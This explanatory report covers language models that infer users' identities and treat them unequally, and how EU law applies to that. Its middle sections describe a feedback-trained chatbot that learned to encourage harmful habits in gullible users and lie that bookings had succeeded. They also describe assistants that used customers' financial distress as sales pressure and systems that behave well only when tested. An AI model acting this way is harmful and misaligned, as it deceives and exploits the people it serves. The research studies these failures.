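Zhong and colleagues tested commercial models from the outside, in a study that Transluce published in August 2026. Claude Code puts the user's e-mail address into the text that the model receives. The researchers added a memory file with a name and a job, and ran the same tasks for 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- prominent people in AI, many of them safety researchers
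- invented people with the same employers as the prominent ones
- famous people outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- invented members of the American public

Claude did four tasks, each with about 100 items. In the first, it chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would act that way. In the other three, it estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions, graded chatbot answers out of 10, and responded to requests that sound harmful but may be innocent. The researchers then subtracted the public's average result from each identity's average.

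Most of the average effects were small. With prominent AI people, Claude's confidence about its own behaviour fell by 1.4 points, its estimated chance of solving a problem fell by 1.5 percentage points, and its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. Claude also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points in the dilemmas and 10 points on the borderline requests, but it refused those requests about as often as it did for other users. The invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, which suggests that the employer and the name both contribute.

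The large effects are concentrated in a few people. The 5-point drop for Amanda Askell, the head of Claude's character training, was nearly eight standard deviations from the public's average. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat borderline requests from the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious, and 13 points less likely to give her what she asked for. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest overall shifts.

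Some of these individual figures are noisy. With about 100 requests per person, chance alone moves a suspicion rate by about 2.8 points. Askell's rate fell by 11 points when the researchers used her published e-mail address, but by only 3.3 points when they used a made-up one. The smaller drop could easily be due to chance.

Claude treated the 70 members of the public much alike, even though they had different names and jobs (fast-food worker, for example). After correction for chance, the standard deviation between them was 0.4 points for confidence, 1 point for suspicion and 1.8 points for refusals. This is fairly reassuring, but none of the tasks involved prices, careers or health, where an assumption about someone's income might matter more.

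Zhong and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. It covered only Askell and four invented people, two with Anthropic addresses and two with Gmail addresses. 22 of the 24 models were less confident with Askell than with the Gmail users, and 16 of these drops were statistically significant. At least 21 models also gave lower grades when the user was Askell, however the researchers presented the answers. No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction, and newer models did not consistently show larger or smaller effects.

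GLM-5.2 was the only other model tested with all 280 identities, though without the exam questions. Safety researchers again took 8 of the top 10 places, but they were mostly different people, and Askell came 45th. It would therefore be hard to predict from one model's results whom another model will treat unusually.

A company that checked for unequal treatment by reading its model's reasoning would often find little sign of it. Claude's reasoning hardly ever mentioned the user, although the researchers could see only a summary of it in some trials. In the 24-model comparison, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. When reasoning was turned off, at least 80% of the average drop in Claude's confidence with prominent AI people remained.

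The researchers think the behaviour is almost certainly an unintended by-product of training, though they have no training records to prove it. The effect with Askell appears in all six model families, and DeepSeek has no obvious reason to train its models to be less confident with an Anthropic employee. However, the companies did choose to train on text in which these people appear.

### Education, nationality and dialect

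Most users are not famous, and a model is more likely to pick up their education or their way of speaking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, placing short biographies before the questions.

All three models gave fewer correct answers to the questions about misconceptions when the user's biography described them as less educated or as a non-native speaker of English. Accuracy generally fell furthest for users described as both. It fell less on the science questions, where GPT-4's drops were not significant. Nationality made less difference on its own. GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no gaps between highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, while Claude did worse for the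 Iranians.

Claude also refused almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models refused these users less than 2% of the time. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those Claude gave to less educated users. Some imitated broken English. In others, Claude told users that a question was too technical for someone with their life experience, although it answered the same question correctly for other people.

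Each question has the same right answer whoever asks it, so helpful tailoring can't explain these results. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human raters who know little about a topic reward answers that match what they already believe, which could teach models to be less accurate with people who seem uneducated, but they did not test this explanation. The models they tested are now very old, the biographies stated the traits outright, and language models wrote many of the biographies, with a lot of caricature.

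Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how models respond when users state an identity and when they only write in a dialect associated with it. They asked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user stated that he was Black, white or Singaporean. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

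Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to complete the sentence for a user who said he was Black than for one who said he was white. For a user who wrote in African American English and didn't mention race, the gap was only 0.6 points. Qwen completed every sentence. Only about 2% of Gemma's failures were refusals on policy grounds. Almost all the rest were evasive replies, such as asking for the full prompt, which are still worse service because the user has to ask again. The dialect versions relied on a few stock phrases that the researchers had prepared with a language model's help, so they may not show how Gemma treats people who speak these dialects.

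### When the result depends on the cue

So a test with biographies would find that Gemma disadvantages Black users, while a test with dialect would find almost nothing. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) examined this problem on a much larger scale in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They gave seven models 1,666 questions and signalled the user's age, gender or race in six ways. Four used a name or an explicit statement, placed either in the hidden instructions or in the user's message. The other two used an earlier conversation, either written by a real person or generated by a language model.

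Names in the hidden instructions produced significant differences between groups in only 1 of the 24 combinations of task and trait tested, while explicit statements in the user's message produced them in 20. Real people's conversations, the most natural cue, produced differences in 9. Another cue produced the same differences in only 2 of those 9.

When models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute, race had opposite effects on their accuracy depending on whether it came from a statement or from past conversations. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), by Tonneau and colleagues, also found that the choice of demographic cue (names, dialect, conversation history or explicit labels) can change the conclusions about personalization and bias.

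This is a strong reason to doubt sweeping claims in either direction. Weeber and colleagues warn that explicit cues may overstate how much models tailor their answers in real use, a warning that applies to the biographies Poole-Dayan and colleagues used. A test based on names alone could just as easily miss real differences. There were also only five conversations for each group, and the researchers did not control their topics, so a difference between groups could reflect a difference in topics.

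The topics people discuss with a language model matter a lot to how it treats them. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Kearney and colleagues found that people's earlier conversations were enough to shift later answers. Non-white users, for example, received lower salary recommendations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues repeated the test and measured how large the differences were. They took about 34,500 conversations between paid participants and chatbots, followed each with questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics, and had three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters answer.

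The differences between groups were often statistically significant but tiny. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On yes-or-no questions, the models answered at most 2.5 out of 50 differently. Individual conversations had far larger effects, up to $20,000 in recommended salary.

Conversation topic best predicted these larger effects. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job searches. Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared pairs of users who had discussed different topics. Gemma's recommendations differed by an average of $1,678 when both users were in the same group and $1,681 when they were in different groups, so being in different groups added $3 to the average difference.

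However, some groups discuss certain topics more than others do. Younger participants talked more about job searches and received slightly lower salary recommendations. A model can therefore disadvantage a group without inferring that anyone belongs to it.

Suppose the woman in the travel example, who has been saving for Honolulu, later asks the same assistant what salary to request in a job interview. It may suggest a lower figure because it has inferred that she has a low income, or only because the conversation has been about saving money. She loses out in both cases, but the assistant has modelled her only in the first, and no one can tell from the answer alone which happened.

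### How a chatbot learned to exploit susceptible users

In these studies, nobody gained from the differences. Training can also reward a model for taking advantage of a trait. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if developers trained a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of ratings from paid workers. The experiments had four steps:

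1. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training and gave almost no harmful answers in most of their settings.
2. Other language models played users who wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice on a risky choice or a political discussion.
3. These simulated users rated the chatbot's replies.
4. The researchers trained the chatbot to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

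At first, every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who felt tempted by drugs or violence. In the booking setting, the booking software returned an error, and users gave poor ratings when told about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to ask whether the trip was a good idea.

Williams and colleagues then changed most of the users seeking emotional support so that they came across as independent and rewarded sound advice. A minority came across as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. The result held when the text no longer described the susceptible users as gullible.

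A simplified calculation shows why. Let q be the share of susceptible users. Suppose they approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of sound advice. The chatbot's approval rate is then:

- q if it encourages everyone
- 1 − q if it gives everyone sound advice
- 1 if it encourages only the susceptible users

With q = 0.02, the rates are 2%, 98% and 100%. Only a chatbot that tells the users apart can reach 100%. That is just two percentage points more than it would get by treating everyone properly, but the ratings include no penalty for telling users apart.

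All of this can happen without the developer wanting to exploit anyone. A company that trained a chatbot this way could truthfully say that it only wanted satisfied users.

Public tests might not reveal the problem either. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about reservations and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

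Williams and colleagues also let a chatbot from the emotional-support setting write out its reasoning. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it expressed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. In a person, this would be evidence of intent. They are more cautious about interpreting the chatbot's reasoning this way, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

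The main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harmful advice, so the experiments can't show how many real users would. They concede that their scenario about risky choices is unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of such users is enough to cause the problem. That minority probably exists, since people often like being told what they want to hear. But the chatbot also has to recognise them. The simulated users came with a description of their character, whereas evidence from real conversations suggests that models' assumptions about people are often weak and wrong.

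Ratings from paid workers carry less of this risk because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the worker who will rate its answer. It can learn to please raters in general, but it can't single out the gullible ones. User ratings remove that protection because the person who writes the messages also gives the rating.

### Newer models with something to sell

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, using 15 much newer models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, as customer-service assistants. In one scenario, an airline passenger asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. One model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When given hidden instructions from the airline to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

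In the basic version of the test, the hidden instructions stated only the company's goal. They did not tell the assistant to use the customer's difficulties. Jiang and colleagues compared customers who disclosed a difficulty with customers who stated the opposite, for example that money was no issue. If e is the share of replies that use the customer's disclosure as a reason or as pressure to do what the company wants, then

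targeting = (e with goal − e without goal, difficulty) − (e with goal − e without goal, no difficulty)

The subtraction removes the extra pressure that a sales goal puts on every customer. Across nine open models, money worries raised the share of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points and emotional distress raised it by 6.7 points. The figures for the newest Gemini model were 21.6 and 19.4 points. Twelve of the 15 models targeted at least one of these difficulties.

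Such exploitation is not inevitable, though. GPT-5.4-mini exploited statements that money was tight less than statements that money was no issue, and it once advised a customer who was short of money against buying the extra it was supposed to sell. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's choice in at most 2.1% of its replies. The open models also put slightly less of this pressure on customers who said they understood little about the subject than on those who said they understood it well.

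These tests do not replicate the work of Williams and colleagues, because the company supplied the goal and the customers stated their difficulties. They do show that a question about intent can be awkward to answer. The airline certainly intends to hand out vouchers, but the model selected the passenger's poverty as a sales argument.

Jiang and colleagues examined single replies to invented customers, so they measured attempts at exploitation, not whether the attempts would work. Other studies have involved real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut and colleagues, tested 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India on decisions about public policy, finance and health. How often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, advisers based on GPT-4o that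 had a hidden objective made the odds of people choosing the worse option five to eight times as high. Participants still rated these advisers as helpful, so good ratings from users are poor evidence that an adviser is harmless.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading models and found that manipulation varied widely between scenarios. The highest rates occurred only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation. Such permission is unusual in deployed products, which is a reason not to assume equally high rates in everyday use. The models' rankings also changed from task to task, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

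### Helpful tailoring, harmful tailoring and no effect

Treating people differently isn't always wrong. Jin and colleagues draw on three schools of moral philosophy to judge when implicit personalisation is appropriate. A simpler test, whether the best answer really depends on the trait, is very useful for the cases here.

Tailoring can help when a user's sex affects what advice they need. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack in many women, so giving men and women identical medical advice could be dangerous. A model that wrongly assumes the patient is a man could do harm in the same way.

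Tailoring is harmful when the best answer is the same for everyone but some users get a worse one, as happened with the science questions. It is also harmful when a model uses someone's difficulty as leverage, as with the voucher. In the travel example, an assistant could use its inference about the woman's income to help her by listing the cheapest fares first, but the same inference could also lead it to leave out the direct flight.

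The hardest thing to show is that a user model has no effect. A small average difference may hide a few people whom the model treats very differently, as it did with the AI researchers. In the experiment where 2% of users were susceptible, a test of the chatbot with 30 randomly chosen users would have a 55% chance of including no susceptible users.

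## Does the EU AI Act reach user modelling that nobody intended?

In experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to exploit susceptible users although nobody had wanted them to. A law against deliberate manipulation would not cover such a chatbot. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has bans on manipulation and exploitation that also apply to unintended effects. But many of its other rules, including those on emotion recognition, depend on what a system is for. These rules may not cover a travel assistant that happens to infer its users' income, because its purpose is to book travel.

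### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the Act lists the practices it bans. Article 5(1)(a), on harmful manipulation, applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. A company or public body places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a technique that is subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive.
3. The technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
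4. The resulting behaviour causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

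According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only where someone intended the system to change people's behaviour. During the negotiations, lawmakers widened the ban to include systems that merely have that effect. After amendments from the European Parliament, they also added manipulative and deceptive techniques, along with the word "purposefully". So they removed a requirement of intent from the condition about changing behaviour, but seem to have added one to the condition about techniques.

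The wording about distorted behaviour closely follows the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under the directive, an authority only has to show that a practice was likely to change the decision of an average consumer, meaning someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. It doesn't have to prove that the practice changed anyone's decision. This is a legal judgement, so the authority doesn't need to show that some percentage of customers fell for the practice. Even accurate information can be misleading if the seller presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

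The average consumer is a poor standard for judging a chatbot that treats users differently, because the chatbot may treat the average user well and a few others very badly. The European Commission therefore allows authorities to consider specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalised.

### Systems that nobody designed to manipulate

The European Commission states that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It says a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because manipulation earns good scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The second is close to what happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

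The Commission takes the same view of deception, which a system may learn because it improves performance on the task. One of its examples is a system that behaves well when it detects that someone is testing it, then resumes its bad behaviour afterwards. Such a system acts on a guess about who is interacting with it.

Another example is a well-being chatbot whose provider wants people to live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and urges them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the provider could expect some of them to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions, the ban applies whatever the provider intended.

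Even the word "objective" can refer to something other than a person's aim. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with implicit objectives, and the Commission concludes that the system itself may pursue the objective of distorting behaviour. The Commission does not explain how an authority would establish a system's objective, but in most cases the authority would not need to, because the effect of distorting behaviour is enough.

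Nor can a provider avoid the ban by selling a chatbot that has no particular purpose. The European Commission applies Article 5 to general-purpose systems and divides the responsibility:

- Providers must not market a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. They should build in effective and verifiable safeguards, as far as the harm is foreseeable and the measures are feasible and proportionate.
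- Deployers must not use a system in a prohibited way or bypass the provider's safeguards.

The Commission expects providers of chatbots that might manipulate users to take measures before release, such as safer design, technical safeguards, user controls and clear information.

### "Purposefully" and "merely incidental"

The European Commission's interpretation could be challenged over the word "purposefully". The Commission takes "purposefully manipulative" to mean techniques that are "designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. "Objectively" shifts the focus from anyone's state of mind to the technique itself. A company's lawyers could argue that "purposefully" must add something to "manipulative", and that a habit that emerged from training had no purpose behind it. They could also point out that the Commission itself wants the bans interpreted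 narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission's interpretation still fits the rest of the sentence better. If every manipulative technique had to be deliberate, the words "or the effect" would add little. They would still cover a company that deliberately used a manipulative technique to keep people chatting and unintentionally distorted their decisions about money. A court could therefore accept or reject the Commission's interpretation.

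The Act's rule on deceptive techniques may not require intent, because the Commission treats them as a separate category to which "purposefully" does not apply. The Commission includes in it false or misleading information that has the effect of deceiving people. An assistant that tells a user that no direct flight exists, when one does, fits this description more easily than it fits "purposefully manipulative".

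The Commission makes two exceptions for accidental behaviour. It does not count a system as purposefully manipulative if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm. A chatbot that incidentally makes things up may not count as deceptive, particularly if the provider has told users about its limitations, has built in safeguards, and does not intend it for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections.

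The Commission does not define "incidental". The word can't just mean "unintended", or the exception would cancel the rule about systems that manipulate without human intent. A more sensible test would be whether the behaviour helped the system succeed in training. The chatbot in the experiments by Williams and colleagues won approval by exploiting susceptible users, so its behaviour was hardly incidental. An assistant that shows fewer flights to someone who sounds poor may just be following patterns in its training text, without having been rewarded for it in training. Much of the behaviour that results from emergent user models is probably of this kind, and whether the ban applies would then depend on the provider's precautions.

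The exception for made-up information is hard to apply from a single conversation, where a false statement that there are no direct flights looks like an ordinary mistake. If the assistant makes it mainly with users who seem to be poor, ordinary error becomes a much less convincing explanation, but someone has to compare many conversations to notice the pattern.

For unintended behaviour, the guidelines turn an effect-based ban into something close to a knowledge-based rule. The European Commission gives particular weight to whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures. It excludes harm from causes they could neither foresee nor control, such as events in a user's private life that lead to depression. In 2022, a provider could plausibly have said that it did not expect a chatbot to treat people differently based on inferred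 traits. That defence is much weaker after several years of published experiments.

The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect whether an authority finds a causal link, but does not say whether opacity favours the company or the user. That could decide a case about an emergent user model, because the user's wording leads to a worse answer through activations that outsiders usually can't inspect.

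### Significant harm

Most of the unequal treatment researchers have measured would not meet the condition of significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To judge its significance, the European Commission considers its severity, duration and reversibility, as well as how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must be material and significant, so a system that cost a million people two euros each would probably not qualify.

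The average gaps of a few hundred dollars that Neplenbroek and colleagues found in salary recommendations would hardly count as significant either. The much larger shifts after some individual conversations could count if someone relied on the advice and accepted a far lower salary.

The Commission's examples show that much remains legal under this ban. A music service may infer its users' moods and choose songs to match, provided it doesn't choose too many depressing ones. A companion app may use human-like emotional design to keep people engaged, as long as it isn't reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. But a chatbot that promotes self-harm, or one that sells fraudulent products and causes heavy losses, can meet the condition.

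The AI Act borrowed its idea of a distorted decision from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which protects people against fairly ordinary losses and has no threshold of significant harm. The Act added that threshold, which limits the idea to serious losses.

### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban also requires significant harm and either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. Unlike the ban on manipulation, it doesn't use the word "purposefully" or require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, so in those two respects it is better suited to emergent user models.

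The European Commission defines exploitation as "objectively making use of" a vulnerability in a harmful way. One of its examples comes very close to an emergent user model. A chatbot is meant to give personalised answers, and nobody designed it to target migrants, but some of its users are migrants. It identifies their vulnerabilities and discontent and makes use of them to push these users towards extremist views and violence.

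However, the ban protects only some people. A "specific" situation means belonging to a vulnerable social or economic group, such as people in extreme poverty or an ethnic minority. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may also qualify. Loneliness does not, although exploiting it may fall under the ban on manipulation. The Commission also excludes targeting based on broad variables that don't determine whether someone belongs to such a group, such as their phone model, the size of their city, and how much and where they travel.

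If biased training data cause a system to disadvantage poorer people by accident, the Commission does not automatically regard this as exploitation, because the system does not target them. But a provider or deployer does exploit them if it knows that the system discriminates unlawfully and that significant harm is likely, and fails to correct it.

An emergent user model can fall on either side of this line. If a chatbot infers that someone is poor and uses that against them, it resembles the chatbot in the migrant example. Neplenbroek and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot can also give worse advice only because the conversation has been about budgets, which looks more like accidental bias.

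### Rules that depend on the intended purpose

Besides its outright bans, the Act imposes duties such as risk management, data governance and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk mainly because of its *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. Article 6 refers to a list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing whether people can repay a loan.

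An emergent user model can't make a system high-risk, because it appears in none of the provider's documents. The classification depends on the system's use, not on what the model infers. A recipe chatbot that infers its users' religion from their questions about pork is not high-risk, while a recruitment tool is high-risk even if it infers nothing about applicants' backgrounds.

Providers could try to exploit this definition by describing their systems very narrowly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make that difficult. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding them in the terms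 of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising or examples encourage them. The law firm PLMJ fairly criticises this for blurring the line between a system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose.

But the draft helps users only indirectly. A general chatbot might become high-risk because employers can foreseeably use it to sort CVs. Its provider would then have to manage the risks of that use, which could include unequal treatment caused by hidden inferences. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by repurposing a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk.

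The Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list from its high-risk classification because they pose little risk, but never those that profile people. Whether an inference nobody requested counts as profiling depends on a definition in data protection law.

### Emotions inferred from typed text

The Act's rules on emotion recognition also depend on the kind of data used. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. These data come from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a person's face, voice or way of walking. The Act bans these systems in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it treats them as high-risk.

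A chatbot that infers sadness from what someone types is not an emotion recognition system under the Act, because the European Commission does not count the content of a text as biometric data. It does count the way a person types. If a user writes "I can't face another night shift", the model may represent her as exhausted and unhappy without meeting the definition, but a system designed to detect the same mood from the rhythm of her keystrokes would meet it.

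Article 5(1)(f), which bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education, does not mention biometric data. The Commission reads it as covering only inferences from biometric data, so that the ban matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. An employee whose boss used a chatbot to infer her mood from her messages could ask a court to apply the article as written, but she would probably have a difficult case, given the Commission's preference for narrow bans.

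A voice assistant that analyses how a person sounds processes biometric data, but the definition also requires the purpose of inferring emotions, which an ordinary voice assistant lacks. However, the Commission suggests in a footnote to its discussion of the ban that the *ability* to infer emotions may be enough when a provider puts a system on the market. Elsewhere it accepts that the provider of a general-purpose system may not know where people will use it. Such a provider can forbid the banned uses in its terms, and must act if it learns that a deployer is ignoring them.

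The Act also bans systems that categorise people by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. For the same reason, this ban does not cover a language model that infers someone's race from a name or a mention of miso soup.

Text-based inferences can still fall under the ban on manipulation. The Commission describes a shop that secretly infers customers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. It calls this manipulation, but the ban would apply only if the harm were significant.

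### The law in late 2026

In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendments entered into force on July 27. They left the bans on manipulation and exploitation unchanged but postponed the main high-risk duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

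| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Original bans, including those on manipulation and exploitation |
| August 2, 2025 | Most rules on penalties |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans added by the Omnibus |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

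The new bans cover AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and lawmakers explicitly addressed unintended results. A provider violates the bans if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer violates them only by using the system for the purpose of producing such material, and lawmakers specifically excluded accidents.

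Article 5(1)(a) contains no such protection for deployers. This suggests that a deployer can violate the ban on manipulation through effects alone, since lawmakers would presumably have required a purpose if they had wanted one. The new test for providers would also suit emergent user models quite well, because a company can check whether an assistant reproducibly offers less to people who sound poor.

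Another amendment makes such tests easier. To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need data about people's ethnicity, which EU law protects especially strictly. The Act used to let only providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose. The European Parliament and Council extended the permission to other providers and to deployers, where the processing is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. They added that the extension creates no obligation to look for bias.

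National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. Other companies that deploy such systems remain under national supervision.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page still directs companies to the February 2025 guidelines on the bans. On May 19, 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

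### The travel assistant under the Act

Suppose the woman who wants to fly to Honolulu lives in the EU. The travel company deploys the assistant, and the Act may also treat the company as the assistant's provider, because it had the assistant developed and offers it under its own name. A national authority would supervise the travel company, since another company developed the language model.

| | Version 1: income classifier | Version 2: unprompted inference | Version 3: inference with no effect |
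|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably | Disputed | No |
| Distorted decision | Probably, as an objective | Probably, as an effect | No |
| Significant harm | No | No | No |
| Banned as manipulation | No | No | No |
| High-risk | Only if it assesses credit | Only if it assesses credit | Only if it assesses credit |

In versions 1 and 2, she can't make an informed decision about her flight, because the European Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the available options. But nine avoidable hours in an airport are unpleasant and temporary, far from significant harm. For the same reason, the ban on exploiting vulnerable people doesn't apply either, and a low income may not be enough to place her in a protected group.

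The high-risk classification is the same in all three versions because it does not depend on the inference. She asked to pay in instalments. If the assistant decided whether she could, it might be assessing her creditworthiness, and the high-risk duties would then apply from December 2027.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is much more promising for the missing flight, because it requires neither significant harm nor intent. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the Court of Justice considered an Austrian travel agency that had advertised certain hotels as available only through its brochure, not knowing that the hotels had also given rooms to a competitor. The Court held that a misleading practice is unfair even if the trader has not been careless. An assistant that falsely tells a customer there are no direct flights would be in a similar position. If it leaves the flight out, an authority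 would have to show that the omission was misleading.

The AI Act is more useful when the stakes are higher. For example, suppose the assistant also sells travel insurance and leaves out the only policy that covers hospital treatment in the United States. The user buys a cheaper policy, needs surgery in Honolulu and owes $60,000.

In version 1, the ban on manipulation would probably apply, because the company designed the system to withhold better offers from people with low incomes. If her income is low enough, the ban on exploitation might also apply. The Commission mentions insurance as a service where charging poorer people more can cause significant financial harm.

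In version 2, lack of intent alone would not protect the company. If the assistant told her that no such policy existed, that could count as deception. If it only failed to mention the policy, the company could argue that the behaviour was neither purposeful nor misleading. In both cases, much would depend on whether the company could have foreseen the problem and what it had done to prevent it. The company would be fairly safe if it had tested whether hints about money change the insurance on offer and had corrected what it found, but it would have a much weaker defence if it had never checked.

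In version 3, she sees the same policies as everyone else, so the assistant uses no manipulative technique and she makes her own decision. The Act's bans do not cover an inference that stays inside the model. If EU law covers such an inference at all, it is through its personal data rules, which can apply even when nobody loses anything.

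## Is an unintended inference "profiling" under data protection law?

Most rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, apply whenever such data is processed. A company that handles someone's data by computer needs a legal ground, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest". A travel company with a chatbot therefore falls under the GDPR from the customer's first message.

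It is less clear which of the GDPR's stricter rules apply when a model infers a user's income while producing an answer. The regulation has special provisions on profiling, sensitive data and automated decisions, and it gives people rights over the data companies hold about them. Lawmakers wrote these rules largely for companies that know what they have inferred.

### How "intended" dropped out of the definition

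The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, restricted decisions based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate" someone. While lawmakers were negotiating the GDPR, the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, wanted to keep the reference to intent. Its *Advice paper on essential elements of a definition* (2013) proposed to define profiling as automated processing "intended to analyse or predict" a person's personality or aspects of it. The Working Party also wanted rules on the creation of profiles, because the draft law dealt only with measures that affected people significantly.

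The European Parliament's 2014 version also contained the word "intended". The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, preferred a different phrase, and the final Article 4(4) follows the Council's wording. It defines profiling as automated processing "consisting of the use of personal data to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, in particular to analyse or predict things like their economic situation, health, interests or behaviour.

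The change suggests that lawmakers wanted a wider definition, but the evidence is weak because "to evaluate" can itself express a purpose. The German ("um ... zu bewerten") and French ("pour évaluer") texts are equally binding and have the same ambiguity.

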